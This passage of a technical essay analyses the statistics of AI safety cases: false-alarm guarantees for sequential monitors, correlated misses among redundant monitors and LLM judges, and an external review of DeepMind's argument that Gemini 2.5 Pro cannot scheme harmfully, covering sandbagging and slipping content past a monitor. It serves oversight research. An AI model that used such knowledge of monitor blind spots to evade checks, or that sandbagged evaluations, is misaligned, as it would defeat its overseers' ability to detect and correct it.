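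*E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) solves this by starting a new bet at every step and adding up the bets' current values. The sum is called an e-detector, and the monitor raises an alarm when it reaches a threshold A. Recent bets have not yet lost much value, so the detector can respond quickly to a new fault. But it guarantees only that the average time to a false alarm is at least A, which is weaker than the guarantee from Ville's inequality that the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most α.

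Suppose a monitor makes one check an hour and A is 1,000. The average time to a false alarm is then at least 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, but a false alarm can still be likely within that time. If false alarms were equally likely at every check and the average were exactly 1,000 checks, 63% of deployments would have one in the first 1,000 hours.

*Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) proves that the chance of a false alarm within the first m checks is at most m/A, where A is the e-detector's threshold. With A = 1,000, that is at most 10% for the first 100 checks. A guarantee on the average alone would allow a monitor to raise a false alarm at the first check in half of all deployments if it waited 2,000 checks in the other half. With five e-detectors, the chance that at least one raises a false alarm in the first 100 checks is at most 50%,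 however they depend on one another. Raising each threshold to 5,000 brings this bound back to 10%.

Higher thresholds delay the detection of real faults. According to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022), the shortest possible average delay grows with the logarithm of the guaranteed time between false alarms. This delay is roughly 22 observations when A is 1,000 and 30 when A is 10,000, for a fault that raises the rate of suspicious events from 10% to 40%.

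Bursts of alerts can invalidate these guarantees. Suppose a harmless weekly maintenance job triggers an alert every minute for an hour. Alerts then occur in 0.6% of all minutes, which is within a 1% limit on average. But once the job has started, the chance of an alert in the next minute is close to 100%, so the limit does not hold given the past. If the monitor bets on an alert rate of 10% against 1%, each alert multiplies the e-value by ten. Two successive alerts raise it from 1 to 100, and the harmless job ends up counting as overwhelming evidence of a fault.

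The developer can fix this by betting only when there have been no alerts for the past hour. The rules allow the developer to skip a bet because of earlier results, and each incident then counts once. The null hypothesis becomes that, after an hour without alerts, the chance of an alert in the next minute is at most 1%. The maintenance job satisfies this because it starts only once in about 10,000 minutes.

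One incident can also trigger several monitors at once. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (2025) therefore considers the average time until a chosen number of streams have had false alarms, not just the time until the first. For example, the developer might respond only when three of its five monitors have raised an alarm. With A at 1,000, the expected number of monitors with a false alarm in the first 100 checks is at most 0.5, so the chance that three or more have one is at most 17%, whatever the dependence between monitors. If false alarms usually share a cause, waiting for three monitors helps much less than it would if the monitors were independent, because the third alarm tends to come at the same time as the first.

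These limits apply only to false alarms, so a switched-off monitor would satisfy them. A developer that cites an absence of alarms in its safety case therefore also needs to measure how quickly its monitors detect real faults, for example by introducing faults deliberately and recording the delay.

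## Joint failure of redundant monitors and judges

Suppose the developer deliberately introduces harmful actions and finds that each of its five monitors misses 5% of them. A harmful action goes unnoticed only if all five monitors miss it. If their misses are independent, this happens about 3 times in 10 million. But if the developer knows nothing about how the misses coincide, it can only be sure that the joint miss rate is at most 5%, the same bound it would have with one monitor.

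### Bounds under any dependence

The Fréchet bounds give the full range of a joint probability for someone who knows only the individual probabilities. If m monitors have miss rates ε₁ to ε_m, then

max(0, 1 − sum of (1 − ε_i)) ≤ P(all miss) ≤ smallest ε_i.

The upper bound holds because each monitor misses every action that they all miss, so the joint miss rate cannot exceed any single monitor's miss rate. The lower bound follows from applying the union bound to the monitors' catch rates. If five monitors each have a miss rate of 5%, the joint miss rate can be anywhere from zero, if no action escapes all five, to 5%, if they all miss exactly the same actions.

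For two monitors, the correlation ρ between their misses determines the joint rate exactly. Eslamimehr (2026), in *SAGE*, a proposed safety architecture for generative AI, gives the formula

P(both miss) = ε₁ε₂ + ρ√(ε₁(1 − ε₁)ε₂(1 − ε₂)).

If two monitors each miss 5% of cases, the share that both miss is 0.25% at zero correlation, about 2.6% at a correlation of 0.5, and 5% at a correlation of 1. Even a correlation of 0.1 almost triples the zero-correlation rate, to 0.7%.

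When two monitors have different miss rates, one can be completely redundant even if the correlation between their misses is low. If one monitor misses 1% of harmful actions and another misses 20%, the correlation between their misses cannot exceed 0.20. At that maximum, the weaker monitor misses every action the better one misses, so it catches nothing that the better one doesn't.

With five monitors, pairwise correlations no longer determine how often all of them miss together. If every pair has a correlation of 0.5, that rate could be anywhere from 0 to 2.6%.

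If the system alerts whenever any of the five monitors does, its false-alarm rate is at least the largest individual rate and at most the sum of all five. If each monitor flags 5% of harmless actions, the combined rate is between 5% and 25%, or 22.6% if the monitors are independent. The combined false-alarm rate is highest when the monitors' false alarms never coincide, whereas the combined miss rate is highest when their misses always coincide. Both worst cases can occur with the same five monitors, because false alarms concern harmless actions and misses concern harmful ones.

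The developer could reduce false alarms by raising an alarm only when more than one monitor flags an action. The table is for hypothetical monitors that each miss 5% of harmful actions and flag 5% of harmless ones.

| Rule for raising an alert | Misses, independent | Misses, worst case | False alarms, independent | False alarms, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor on its own | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
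| Any of five | 0.00003% | 5% | 22.6% | 25% |
| At least two of five | 0.003% | 6.3% | 2.3% | 12.5% |
| At least three of five | 0.12% | 8.3% | 0.12% | 8.3% |

A harmful action escapes the three-of-five rule if at least three monitors miss it. Each monitor misses 5% of harmful actions, so the average number of misses per harmful action is 5 × 5% = 0.25, and at most 0.25/3, or 8.3%, of harmful actions can escape. A majority vote of five monitors can therefore be worse than a single monitor on both measures.

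With the same figures, silence from one monitor is 19 times as probable if the action is harmless (95%) as if it is harmful (5%). For silence from all five, the ratio would be about 2.5 million if the monitors were independent. In the worst case it is only 15, which makes five silent monitors weaker evidence of harmlessness than one. This happens when all five miss the same 5% of harmful actions but raise false alarms on different harmless ones, so that they are all silent on only 75% of harmless actions.

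### Why separately built programs fail together

Software engineers once hoped to make critical systems reliable by having separate teams write programs to the same specification, because they expected that the programs would rarely fail on the same input. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested programs written separately and found that they did not fail independently. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) relates this work to the checks that developers now place around AI agents.

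Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee showed that programs can fail together even if the teams share nothing, simply because some inputs are harder than others. Applied to monitors, let θ be the probability that a separately built monitor misses a particular action. Two such monitors both miss that action with probability θ². Averaged over all harmful actions,

P(both miss) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

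The variance is zero only if every action is equally hard to catch. Suppose each monitor misses 41% of the hardest 10% of harmful actions and 1% of the rest. Its overall miss rate is still 5%. Two monitors then both miss 1.7% of harmful actions, compared with 0.25% under independence. Five monitors all miss 0.12%, about 3,700 times the rate under independence, even though they have no fault in common.

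Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model to programs built by different methods, for which different inputs may be hard. The variance then becomes a covariance, which can be negative. If a separate 10% of actions are hard for a second kind of monitor, one monitor of each kind will together miss only 0.09% of harmful actions, fewer than if they failed independently. By this argument, a developer should look for monitors for which different actions are hard, and having separate teams build the same kind of monitor does not achieve that.

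### Measured failures of monitors and agents

Yang tested five checks on an AI agent's proposed actions: a set of 174 text-matching rules and four language-model judges. The test included 560 actions that the checks should have blocked. Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of these actions, and both missed the same 5.2%, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent. The rules missed 13.4%. The rules and one of those two judges both missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected under independence. However, that 1.3% is only seven actions, and Yang's formal tests could not establish that the rules and judges were independent.

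All five checks missed the same two of the 560 actions, or 0.36%. Multiplying their individual miss rates would have predicted a joint miss rate of about 4 in a million. The five checks together did better than the best single check, which missed 1.4%, but a safety case based on the multiplied rates would have overstated the protection about a thousandfold.

Part of that discrepancy depends on how one counts requests for human review. The best judge requested review for 47 of the 560 actions. If these requests count as misses, its miss rate rises to 9.8%, and the predicted joint miss rate for the five checks rises to about 4 in 100,000. Under either count, two actions got past all five checks. A request should count as a catch only if a person is available to do the review.

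Making one check more accurate does not necessarily improve the whole stack. Yang added rules for cloud systems, which cut the rule set's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting review as a miss. But in any group of three judges, at least one had already caught each action that the new rules caught. A developer deciding which monitor to improve should therefore measure how many of the actions missed by all the other monitors each improvement would catch.

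The Fréchet bounds also apply to the false alarms in this experiment. Three of the judges wrongly flagged 16, 4 and 18 of 379 harmless actions. A system that blocked an action whenever any of the three flagged it would have blocked between 18 and 38 of the harmless actions, or 4.7% to 10%.

These are averages over fixed collections of written examples, and nobody adapted attacks to the checks. Yang warns that the results describe these collections, not the worst case.

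Copies of one model can be even more likely to fail together. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026), two instances of a small Mistral model worked in sequence on 6,000 retail and financial tasks, and fixed code scored each result. The first instance failed on 39.4% of the tasks and the second on 37.2%. Both failed on 36.3%, compared with the 14.6% expected if their failures were independent. Of the 2,418 tasks on which at least one failed, both failed on 2,177, or 90%.

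Some of this overlap probably arose because the second agent worked from the first one's output and could repeat its mistakes. But the overlap was still 83% to 85% when the researchers ran copies that could not see each other's work. The model also failed on more than a third of its tasks, so the 90% figure does not directly apply to a monitor that misses 5%.

The overlap can also mislead when failure rates differ. In another arm of the experiment, the much stronger Grok 4.5 worked first and the Mistral model second. Both failed on only 29% of the tasks where at least one failed, yet the Mistral model failed on all 33 tasks that Grok 4.5 failed. For a backup monitor, the more useful figure is how often it misses an action that the main monitor has missed.

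### How many judges a panel is worth

Language models from different companies often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. On the first leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% if they had picked randomly among the wrong answers. On the second, they agreed 42% of the time, against 13% for random picks. More accurate models tended to agree more on their errors, even when they came from different companies.

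This measure includes only questions that both models got wrong, so it does not show how often both are wrong. It still matters for automated judging, because Kim and colleagues found that a judge model overrated less accurate models by marking a wrong answer as correct whenever the judge would have given the same one.

Kohli (2026) measured how much independent information a panel of judges provides in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. Kohli counted a judgement as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 people. The effective number of judges is the actual number, k, divided by the design effect, 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where ρ is now the average correlation between the judges' errors. With an average correlation of 0.391, the nine judges were worth 2.18 independent ones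 (95% interval 2.07 to 2.31). At that correlation, a panel of any size would be worth no more than 2.6 independent judges.

The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, almost the same as the best single judge's 71.8%. Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Kohli deliberately chose many items on which people disagreed, so some of these shared errors may be reasonable readings that the human majority rejected. But the effective number of independent judges was similar on two other datasets, at 2.35 and 2.48.

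Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that errors were more strongly correlated among more capable judges. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose the better of two answers 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together provided only as much evidence as 1.41 independent judges. Ten weaker judges, made by running five open-weight models with two prompts each, provided as much evidence as about 3.5 independent judges.

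Treating every vote as independent can also change the result of a comparison. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew sets of 100 answer pairs from one subject category. They found a significant difference in 79% of the sets with a test that counted all ten judges' votes separately, but in only 52% with a test that counted each answer pair once.

The effective number of judges describes the precision of their average vote, and a developer should not use it to calculate how often they all fail. Kohli's judges had a typical error rate of 32.4%. Treating them as 2.18 independent judges would predict that all are wrong on 0.324^2.18, or 8.6%, of items, but the observed figure was 5.1%. The calculation can also underestimate joint failure. Five monitors with 5% miss rates and the same correlation as the judges, 0.391, would count as 1.95 independent monitors, which suggests a joint miss rate of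 0.3%, but the true rate could be as high as 2.1%.

Yang proposes a different count that starts from the joint miss rate:

ln(joint miss rate) / ln(typical miss rate),

where the typical rate is the geometric mean of the individual ones. The result is the number of independent checks with that typical rate that would miss equally often. Kohli's nine judges are worth 2.6 by this count. Yang's two judges with miss rates of 10.5% are worth 1.3, and all five checks are worth 2.2, or 2.8 if requests for human review count as misses. This count describes joint failure correctly, but only because someone has already measured it.

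### Bounding joint failure from measured overlaps

The most direct approach is to run all five monitors on the same harmful actions and count how many escape them all. Each action then gives one pass-or-fail result for the whole stack, so the zero-failure bound applies. If no action in 1,000 independent tests escapes all five, the 95% upper bound on the joint miss rate is 0.30%, no matter how the monitors depend on one another. For Yang's stack, two joint misses in 560 give an upper bound of 1.1%. But to confirm a rate of 3 in 10 million this way, the developer would need to test about 9.6 million harmful actions without a joint miss.

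Sometimes a developer has tested monitors only in smaller groups, perhaps because it added them at different times. Bhardwaj and colleagues use a linear program to find what such partial data can guarantee. For five monitors it works as follows:

1. List the 32 possible patterns of catches and misses, and treat the probability of each pattern as unknown.
2. Require the probabilities to be nonnegative, to add up to 1 and to match every measured rate. If monitors 1 and 2 together miss 1% of actions, for example, the patterns in which both miss must add up to 1%.
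3. Search all the remaining possibilities for the one with the highest rate of system failure.

The true distribution is one of those that fit all the measurements, so the system cannot fail more often than this maximum. The bound is also as tight as the measurements allow, because at least one of those distributions attains it.

Suppose each of five monitors misses 5% of actions, and the developer has found that any two of them both miss 1%. All five can miss an action only if every pair does, so the upper bound on the miss rate for the any-of-five rule drops from 5% to 1%. For the three-of-five rule, the program's bound drops from 8.3% to 3.3%.

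Measured rates have sampling errors, so in practice the program uses a confidence interval for each rate, wide enough that all the intervals hold at once with 95% confidence. This can make the resulting bound much weaker. Bhardwaj and colleagues applied the method to four copies of one model on 717 tasks to find a lower bound on how often all four succeed. The observed rate was 53.3%. The guaranteed minimum was only 24.6% when the program used the success rates of single agents and pairs, and rose to 41.2% when it also used the rates for groups of three.

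Most of that shortfall was due to sampling error. Exact rates for single agents and pairs would have placed the joint success rate between 50.8% and 55.7%. Since all four agents had attempted the same tasks, directly counting their joint successes would have guaranteed a rate of about 50%. The linear program is therefore a fallback for when nobody has tested the whole system. Like the direct count, it allows any dependence between agents but requires the tasks to be independent.

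A similar program can check an agent's actions as they happen. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that is about to send out material based on two messages. A classifier estimates that one message has a 45% chance of containing confidential information and the other a 25% chance. A monitor that blocks only messages above 50% would let both through. But the chance that at least one is confidential is between 45% and 70%, depending on how the two are related, so a monitor that has to keep the overall risk below 50% should block the action.

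The number of patterns doubles with each additional uncertain fact, so the exact calculation soon becomes too slow to run during a task. Solko-Breslin and colleagues replace it with a faster one that uses only individual facts and pairs of facts. Its bound is looser but never too low, provided the error rates supplied to it are correct. The method assumes that an attacker cannot change those rates.

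### Fitting a model of the dependence

Another option is to fit a statistical model to the overlaps and calculate the joint failure rate from it. In one common model, each component has a hidden, normally distributed score, which is the sum of a factor shared by all components and a factor specific to that component. The component fails when its score falls below a threshold.

Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that a wrong statistical model can become more misleading as the developer collects more data. Its estimate differs from the true value by a fixed amount however large the sample size n, while the width of the confidence interval around the estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If the model overstates reliability, the whole interval eventually lies above the true value.

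To demonstrate this, the researchers considered three components that each succeed 60% of the time, with each pair succeeding together 46.5% of the time. Under the normal model, all three succeed together 39.2% of the time. Another distribution has the same rates for single components and pairs, but all three succeed together only 33.0% of the time. The researchers drew data from each distribution, fitted the normal model and calculated a 95% lower bound on the probability that all three succeed. The table shows how often that bound was correct in 200 repetitions.

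| Number of tests | Normal model correct | Normal model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 95% | 36% |
| 500 | 96% | 7% |
| 1,000 | 96% | 3% |
| 2,000 | 94% | 1% |

The two distributions are identical in their single-component and pairwise behavior, so no check on single components or pairs could have revealed the problem. The linear program's bound was correct in all 1,600 repetitions.

The researchers chose the second distribution because it was the least favourable one that matched the pairwise statistics, so the experiment does not show how often real systems behave this way. There is some evidence that they do. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems and found that all of them failed on 17, or 5.2%. A normal model with a single shared factor, fitted to the pairwise correlations, predicted 2.1%, and a version that used every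 pair's own correlation predicted 2.3%. Using the ordinary correlation between right and wrong answers instead of the correlation between hidden scores lowered the prediction from 2.1% to 0.16%, a factor of 13.

Seventeen problems is a small count, so the 95% interval for the joint failure rate is wide, from 3.0% to 8.1%. Even its lower end, however, is above the models' predictions. Errors in the answer key could account for some of the excess, because a wrong key would mark every correct model wrong. Chen recommends estimating the joint failure rate directly and putting an exact confidence bound on it.

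### The limit set by common causes

Eslamimehr's common-cause bound separates failures that disable every monitor at once from those that affect each monitor independently. Let γ be the probability of a shared failure, such as the loss of the log feed that all the monitors read. If the monitors miss independently at all other times, with miss rates ε₁ to ε_m, then

P(all miss) ≤ γ + (1 − γ) × ε₁ × … × ε_m.

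The γ term is for the worst case, in which every monitor misses every harmful action during a shared failure. The table gives the bound for monitors that each miss 5% of harmful actions when there is no shared failure.

| Chance of a shared failure | Two monitors | Three monitors | Five monitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 0.01% | 0.00003% |
| 0.1% | 0.35% | 0.11% | 0.10% |
| 1% | 1.2% | 1.01% | 1.00% |

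If the chance of a shared failure is 1%, a developer that needs to use this bound to show a joint miss rate below 0.5% has to make the shared failure less likely, because adding or improving monitors cannot lower the bound enough.

The developer also has to show that γ is small, and the monitors' outputs may not help. Afrin and Shihab proved that agreement within a panel of judges cannot reveal an error that all the judges share. The developer therefore needs test actions that it already knows to be harmful. To establish that γ is at most 0.1%, it would need 2,995 independent tests without a shared failure, the same number it would need to establish a joint miss rate of at most 0.1% by counting joint misses directly.

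The bound suits faults that disable every monitor at once, but it handles differences in difficulty poorly. In the earlier example, where 10% of harmful actions were hard to catch, all five monitors missed 0.12% of harmful actions without any shared fault. A developer that set γ to zero would calculate a joint miss rate of 3 in 10 million. If it treated every hard action as a shared failure, γ would be 10%, and the bound would be weaker than the 5% guaranteed for a single monitor.

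Eslamimehr sees the bound as an argument for using different vendors, training data and kinds of input. The evidence that changing vendors helps is weak. Bhardwaj and colleagues found that replacing one of two identical models with a different model significantly reduced the association between failures, but whether the replacement came from the same vendor made no consistent difference. The replacements also differed in ability, and the experiment could not separate the effect of ability from the effect of using a different model. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, the average correlation between errors was 0.42 for leading models from different companies and 0.40 for three Gemini models.

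Larger differences between judges seem to help more. The correlation between leading models and the small open-weight ones was only 0.07, and a panel of six leading and five open-weight judges was worth 3.8 independent judges, compared with 1.9 for the six alone. But the small models were much less accurate. The mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone.

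Yang's text-matching rules work very differently from a language model, which may explain why their misses overlapped so little with the judges'. On an unfamiliar collection of risky scripts from another research team, where every check missed most cases, the overlap rose to about halfway between independence and the maximum possible. The rules also missed 53% of the harmful actions in a collection covering cloud systems and other areas they were not written for. Even if those misses were independent of a judge's, adding the rules would stop only about half of the harmful actions that the judge let through.

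## How much assurance the statistics add to a safety case

The developer's 50 failed campaigns give a 95% upper bound of 5.8% on the rate at which a campaign succeeds. A regulator could check that calculation, agree with it, and still have good reason to block the release, because the calculation is one step in a longer argument. To get from the test results to "acceptably safe", the developer needs five premises:

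1. The tests measure the property named in the safety claim.
2. The results depend on one another only in ways that the analysis allows for.
3. The stated error rate applies to what the developer actually did.
4. The developer's way of combining separate lines of evidence is sound.
5. The model will behave in use as it did in testing.

### Objections and replies

Most tests measure a proxy. A model with a dangerous ability can fail a test of it because it lacks something else, such as persistence or skill with tools, and more tests of the same kind will repeat the mistake. The developer can respond by showing that its tests detect the ability in a positive control, a model known to have it. The strength of this evidence depends on how closely the control resembles the model being assessed, since an ability may be much easier to detect in a model trained to show it crudely than in one that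 acquired it in ordinary training.

A critic can object to the assumed dependence because a test record with no failures contains almost no information about it. Salako and Zhao showed that even a slight belief in correlation can eventually make further successes reduce confidence in the system. The developer can respond by assuming less, for example by counting whole campaigns instead of individual tests or using a procedure that tolerates any dependence. The resulting bound is weaker, and the developer must still use facts about how it ran the tests to defend any independence it continues to assume.

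An error rate applies to the whole testing procedure, including the choice of what to test and when to stop. If the developer dropped two metrics after seeing poor scores, or looked for faults in the harness only after bad runs, the 5% error rate no longer applies. The developer can prevent this by recording the null hypothesis, threshold and stopping rule in advance, so that a reviewer can compare the plan with the report.

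The usual objection to combining several lines of evidence is that they share a judge, a harness or a set of assumptions, so multiplying their probabilities overstates how strong they are together. A developer can instead add up the probabilities that each line of evidence is wrong. This doesn't require independence, but the total is often discouragingly high.

Finally, users may differ from testers, and a model may behave differently when its input looks like a test. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) state their assumptions about these differences as claims that need their own support. These include the claims that the test requests represent what malicious users would ask, that red-team members are on average more competent than novice attackers, and that the model's behaviour in the evaluation represents its behaviour in deployment.

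In the example, the developer also keeps red-teaming after release and forecasts the risk one month ahead, an arbitrary period. If the forecast approaches the limit, the developer has that month to repair the safeguards or restrict access. The claim about deployment then only has to hold for a month at a time. This works for risks that grow gradually, as attackers share new methods. It offers little protection against a model that also behaves well in every later test, or against harm that happens all at once.

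### Why a 5% error rate is not a 5% chance of being wrong

As the earlier example of 1,000 submitted models showed, a test that rarely passes unsafe models can still issue many false certificates. The chance that a model is unsafe after it has passed also depends on the test's power and on u, the probability that the model was unsafe before anyone tested it. If an unsafe model passes with probability α, then

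P(unsafe | pass) = αu / (αu + power × (1 − u)).

With α at 5% and 80% power, the probability that a certified model is unsafe is 0.7% when u is 10%, 5.9% when u is 50%, and 36% when u is 90%. If the power were 5%, safe and unsafe models would be equally likely to pass, so a pass would leave the probability that the model is unsafe at u.

In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) prefer this Bayesian approach because it gives a probability for the event people care about. The approach requires someone to state and defend a prior, which is hard for a new kind of AI model.

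The same formula shows how much a doubtful premise weakens the assurance. Suppose the test has probability d of being worthless, perhaps because the judge cannot recognise the harm. Unsafe models would then pass as often as safe ones, 80% of the time. With that possibility included, an unsafe model's chance of passing is (1 − d)α + 0.8d. The table gives the probability that a model that passes is unsafe, assuming safe and unsafe were equally likely before the test.

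| Chance that the test is worthless | α = 5% | α = 1% | α = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.9% | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 1.1% |
| 10% | 13.5% | 10.0% | 9.2% |

With a 10% doubt about the test, cutting the error rate α from 5% to 0.1% would reduce the probability only from 13.5% to 9.2%. Cutting the doubt to 1% while leaving α at 5% would reduce it to 6.7%. Past a certain point, the developer would do better to spend money on checking the judge than on more prompts.

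### DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not scheme harmfully

In a safety case published in 2025, Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. This kind of argument does not require proof that the model's goals are good.

Six outside reviewers led by Stephen Barrett examined the case in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). They describe an argument with two branches:

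- To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness, which includes knowing facts about itself and its deployment and being able to use them.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the necessary stealth or the necessary awareness, because it did poorly on tests of each.

If a schemer needs both abilities, lacking either one is enough to prevent scheming, so DeepMind's conclusion could still hold if the tests were wrong about one of them. But some errors would affect both results. For example, a model that was sandbagging, meaning deliberately underperforming, could fail both the stealth tests and the awareness tests. The second set of tests might then add no protection, as with redundant monitors.

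DeepMind used 11 tests of situational awareness. The reviewers found that nine were variations on one pattern, in which the model has to notice that it cannot finish a task unless it changes a configuration file. The other two involved repairing a broken tool and finding information in logs. The reviewers concluded that DeepMind had about three distinct tests.

A hypothetical example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model with the dangerous ability would still fail any given test half the time. It would fail all of 11 independent tests about once in 2,000 attempts, but all of three independent tests once in eight. Failing every test would therefore be strong evidence of inability with 11 independent tests, but fairly weak evidence with three.

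The five stealth tests were also less informative than their number suggests. The reviewers thought two of them were informative. One required the model to cover its tracks, and the other required it to get forbidden content past an active monitor. A long strategic task was harder to interpret, because a model could fail it through poor planning. The reviewers thought a test of sabotaging decisions measured persuasion more than stealth. In that test, models swayed people without detection 35% to 56% of the time.

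For each claim, the reviewers asked whether the evidence would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. They answered on a five-point scale from strong confirmation to disconfirmation.

| Claim | Stealth | Situational awareness |
|---|---|---|
| The tests capture the relevant ability | Moderate confirmation | Weak confirmation |
| The model does poorly on the tests | Moderate confirmation | Moderate confirmation |
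| The model lacks the ability that matters in deployment | Weak confirmation | Weak confirmation |

The most important claim has the weakest confirmation. Most of the awareness tests were single sessions in which the model worked as an agent on a Linux system. In real use, prompts and stored memory could supply facts that the model failed to discover for itself, and software that chains many harmless-looking steps could supply some of the stealth.

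The reviewers gave no numbers in their main assessment. They considered the necessary probabilities highly subjective. The pieces of evidence also overlapped, so they were not independent, and the main disputes were about what the tests measured and whether the results carried over to deployment. The two reviewers who weighed the evidence found that the exercise helped their own thinking, but they did not find its outputs directly useful. Multiplying 16 likelihood ratios would have produced a meaningless figure. Still, a reader cannot tell whether "weak" means that the results were twice as probable if the claim was true than if it was false, or five times as probable. A rough range for each group of tests would have made the judgement easier to challenge.

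The reviewers also disputed the premise that a schemer needs exceptional stealth. DeepMind reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled humans from causing severe harm. The reviewers' main counterexample is the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when a faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows systems and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. An accident is an imperfect guide to sabotage, because the people responsible had nothing to hide, but the outage shows that one bad change can get past ordinary controls. Their other leading example is weaker, because the more than $460 million that Knight Capital lost through a bad software release in 2012 is below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe financial harm.

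DeepMind had raised many of the objections itself. It acknowledged in its paper that the tests may be too hard or too specific, that the human baselines were few and noisy, and that sandbagging or awareness of being evaluated could explain a poor result. It still expected the case to hold in the near future. DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review started and was able to comment on a draft.

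In DeepMind's defence, the reviewers judged the safety case by the standard for a deployment decision without knowing whether it had supported such a decision or was exploratory research. They praised its clear structure and the release of its tests, and said the gaps they found reflect the state of the field. If DeepMind had not released the tests, nobody outside the company could have discovered that nine of the 11 were so similar.

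### Adding up doubts

The reviewers followed a method that Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) set out in *Assurance 2.0*. Bloomfield was also on the review team. An assessor first checks that the argument is logically sound, and only then assigns each supporting claim a probability and uses these to derive a figure for the main claim.

If the main claim needs every supporting claim to be true, and the claims are independent, the assessor can multiply their probabilities. Otherwise, the assessor can add the doubts, where the doubt about a claim is the probability that it is false:

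P(main claim is false) ≤ doubt 1 + doubt 2 + … + doubt n.

Adding doubts is another use of the union bound, so it doesn't require independence, although *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) lists independence as an assumption of both methods.

Barrett and colleagues tried both methods on a fragment of a safety case about cyberattacks. Its main claim is that a developer would detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. Three supporting claims cover detection within one day, revision of the safety case within five, and shutdown within one. Four further claims justify the steps of the argument. Multiplying invented probabilities of between 60% and 90% for these seven claims gives 17% confidence in the main claim. The doubts add up to 150%, so adding them sets no minimum above zero for that confidence.

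The next table assumes seven necessary claims with the same probability. The last column applies if the claims are either all true or all false.

| Confidence in each claim | Guaranteed under any dependence | If independent | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0% | 21% | 80% |
| 95% | 65% | 70% | 95% |
| 99% | 93% | 93.2% | 99% |
| 99.3% | 95.1% | 95.2% | 99.3% |

To be 95% confident in the main claim without relying on positive correlation, the assessor has to be about 99.3% confident in each of the seven components, whether or not they are independent. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could be this confident in claims about future events, and a complete safety case has many more than seven components.

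Positive correlation helps here, although it was harmful for redundant monitors. The main claim needs all seven supporting claims to be true, which is more likely if they tend to be true or false together. Barrett and colleagues observe that the same budget, staff and research may support detection, revision and shutdown. A good team might make all three claims true. A fixed budget could have the opposite effect, because money spent on detection isn't available for shutdown. An assessor who adds up the doubts about each claim doesn't have to decide which effect is larger.

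One complaint about both methods is that they penalise thoroughness, since each additional claim lowers the calculated confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby allow assessors to raise the figures when an argument proceeds in small, well-justified steps, but Barrett and colleagues call such adjustments ad hoc and subjective. The complaint is only partly fair, because omitting a claim that the argument needs raises the calculated confidence without making the system any safer.

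Other methods record more than a single probability. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) divides an opinion about each claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. This distinguishes an assessor who has seen strong evidence on both sides from one who has seen none. In the paper's worked example, lowering confidence in one assumption made the main claim less probable and less certain. Such a calculation can show which assumptions most need evidence, but the opinions it starts from are still somebody's judgement.

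### When a second line of argument helps

When either of two arguments would be enough to support the claim, an assessor can multiply the doubts they leave only if the arguments fail independently, as with the miss rates of two monitors.

*The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) gives a probability model of two arguments for the claim that a safety system fails on fewer than one in 1,000 demands. One argument is that the system passed 4,602 tests without a failure. The other is that engineers formally verified the program against its specification. Testing is unreliable if the oracle, which decides whether each output is right, is wrong, and verification is unreliable if the specification is wrong. These two problems tend to occur together, because someone who misunderstood the task may have written both the oracle and the specification.

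If the oracle were certain to be correct, 4,602 clean tests would give a 99% upper bound of about one in 1,000 on the failure rate. The table shows the remaining doubt when the oracle and the specification may each be wrong and their errors are positively correlated.

| Chance that each is correct | Doubt after verification only | Doubt after testing only | Doubt after both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 12% | 7.4% | 6.2% |
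| 60% | 18% | 14% | 12% |
| 40% | 23% | 20% | 19% |

Adding verification to testing reduces the doubt in every row, but only by about one or two percentage points. In a more favourable example, each argument alone left a doubt of 12%, and the two together left 4.5%. That is a large improvement, although multiplying the two doubts would have given 1.4%.

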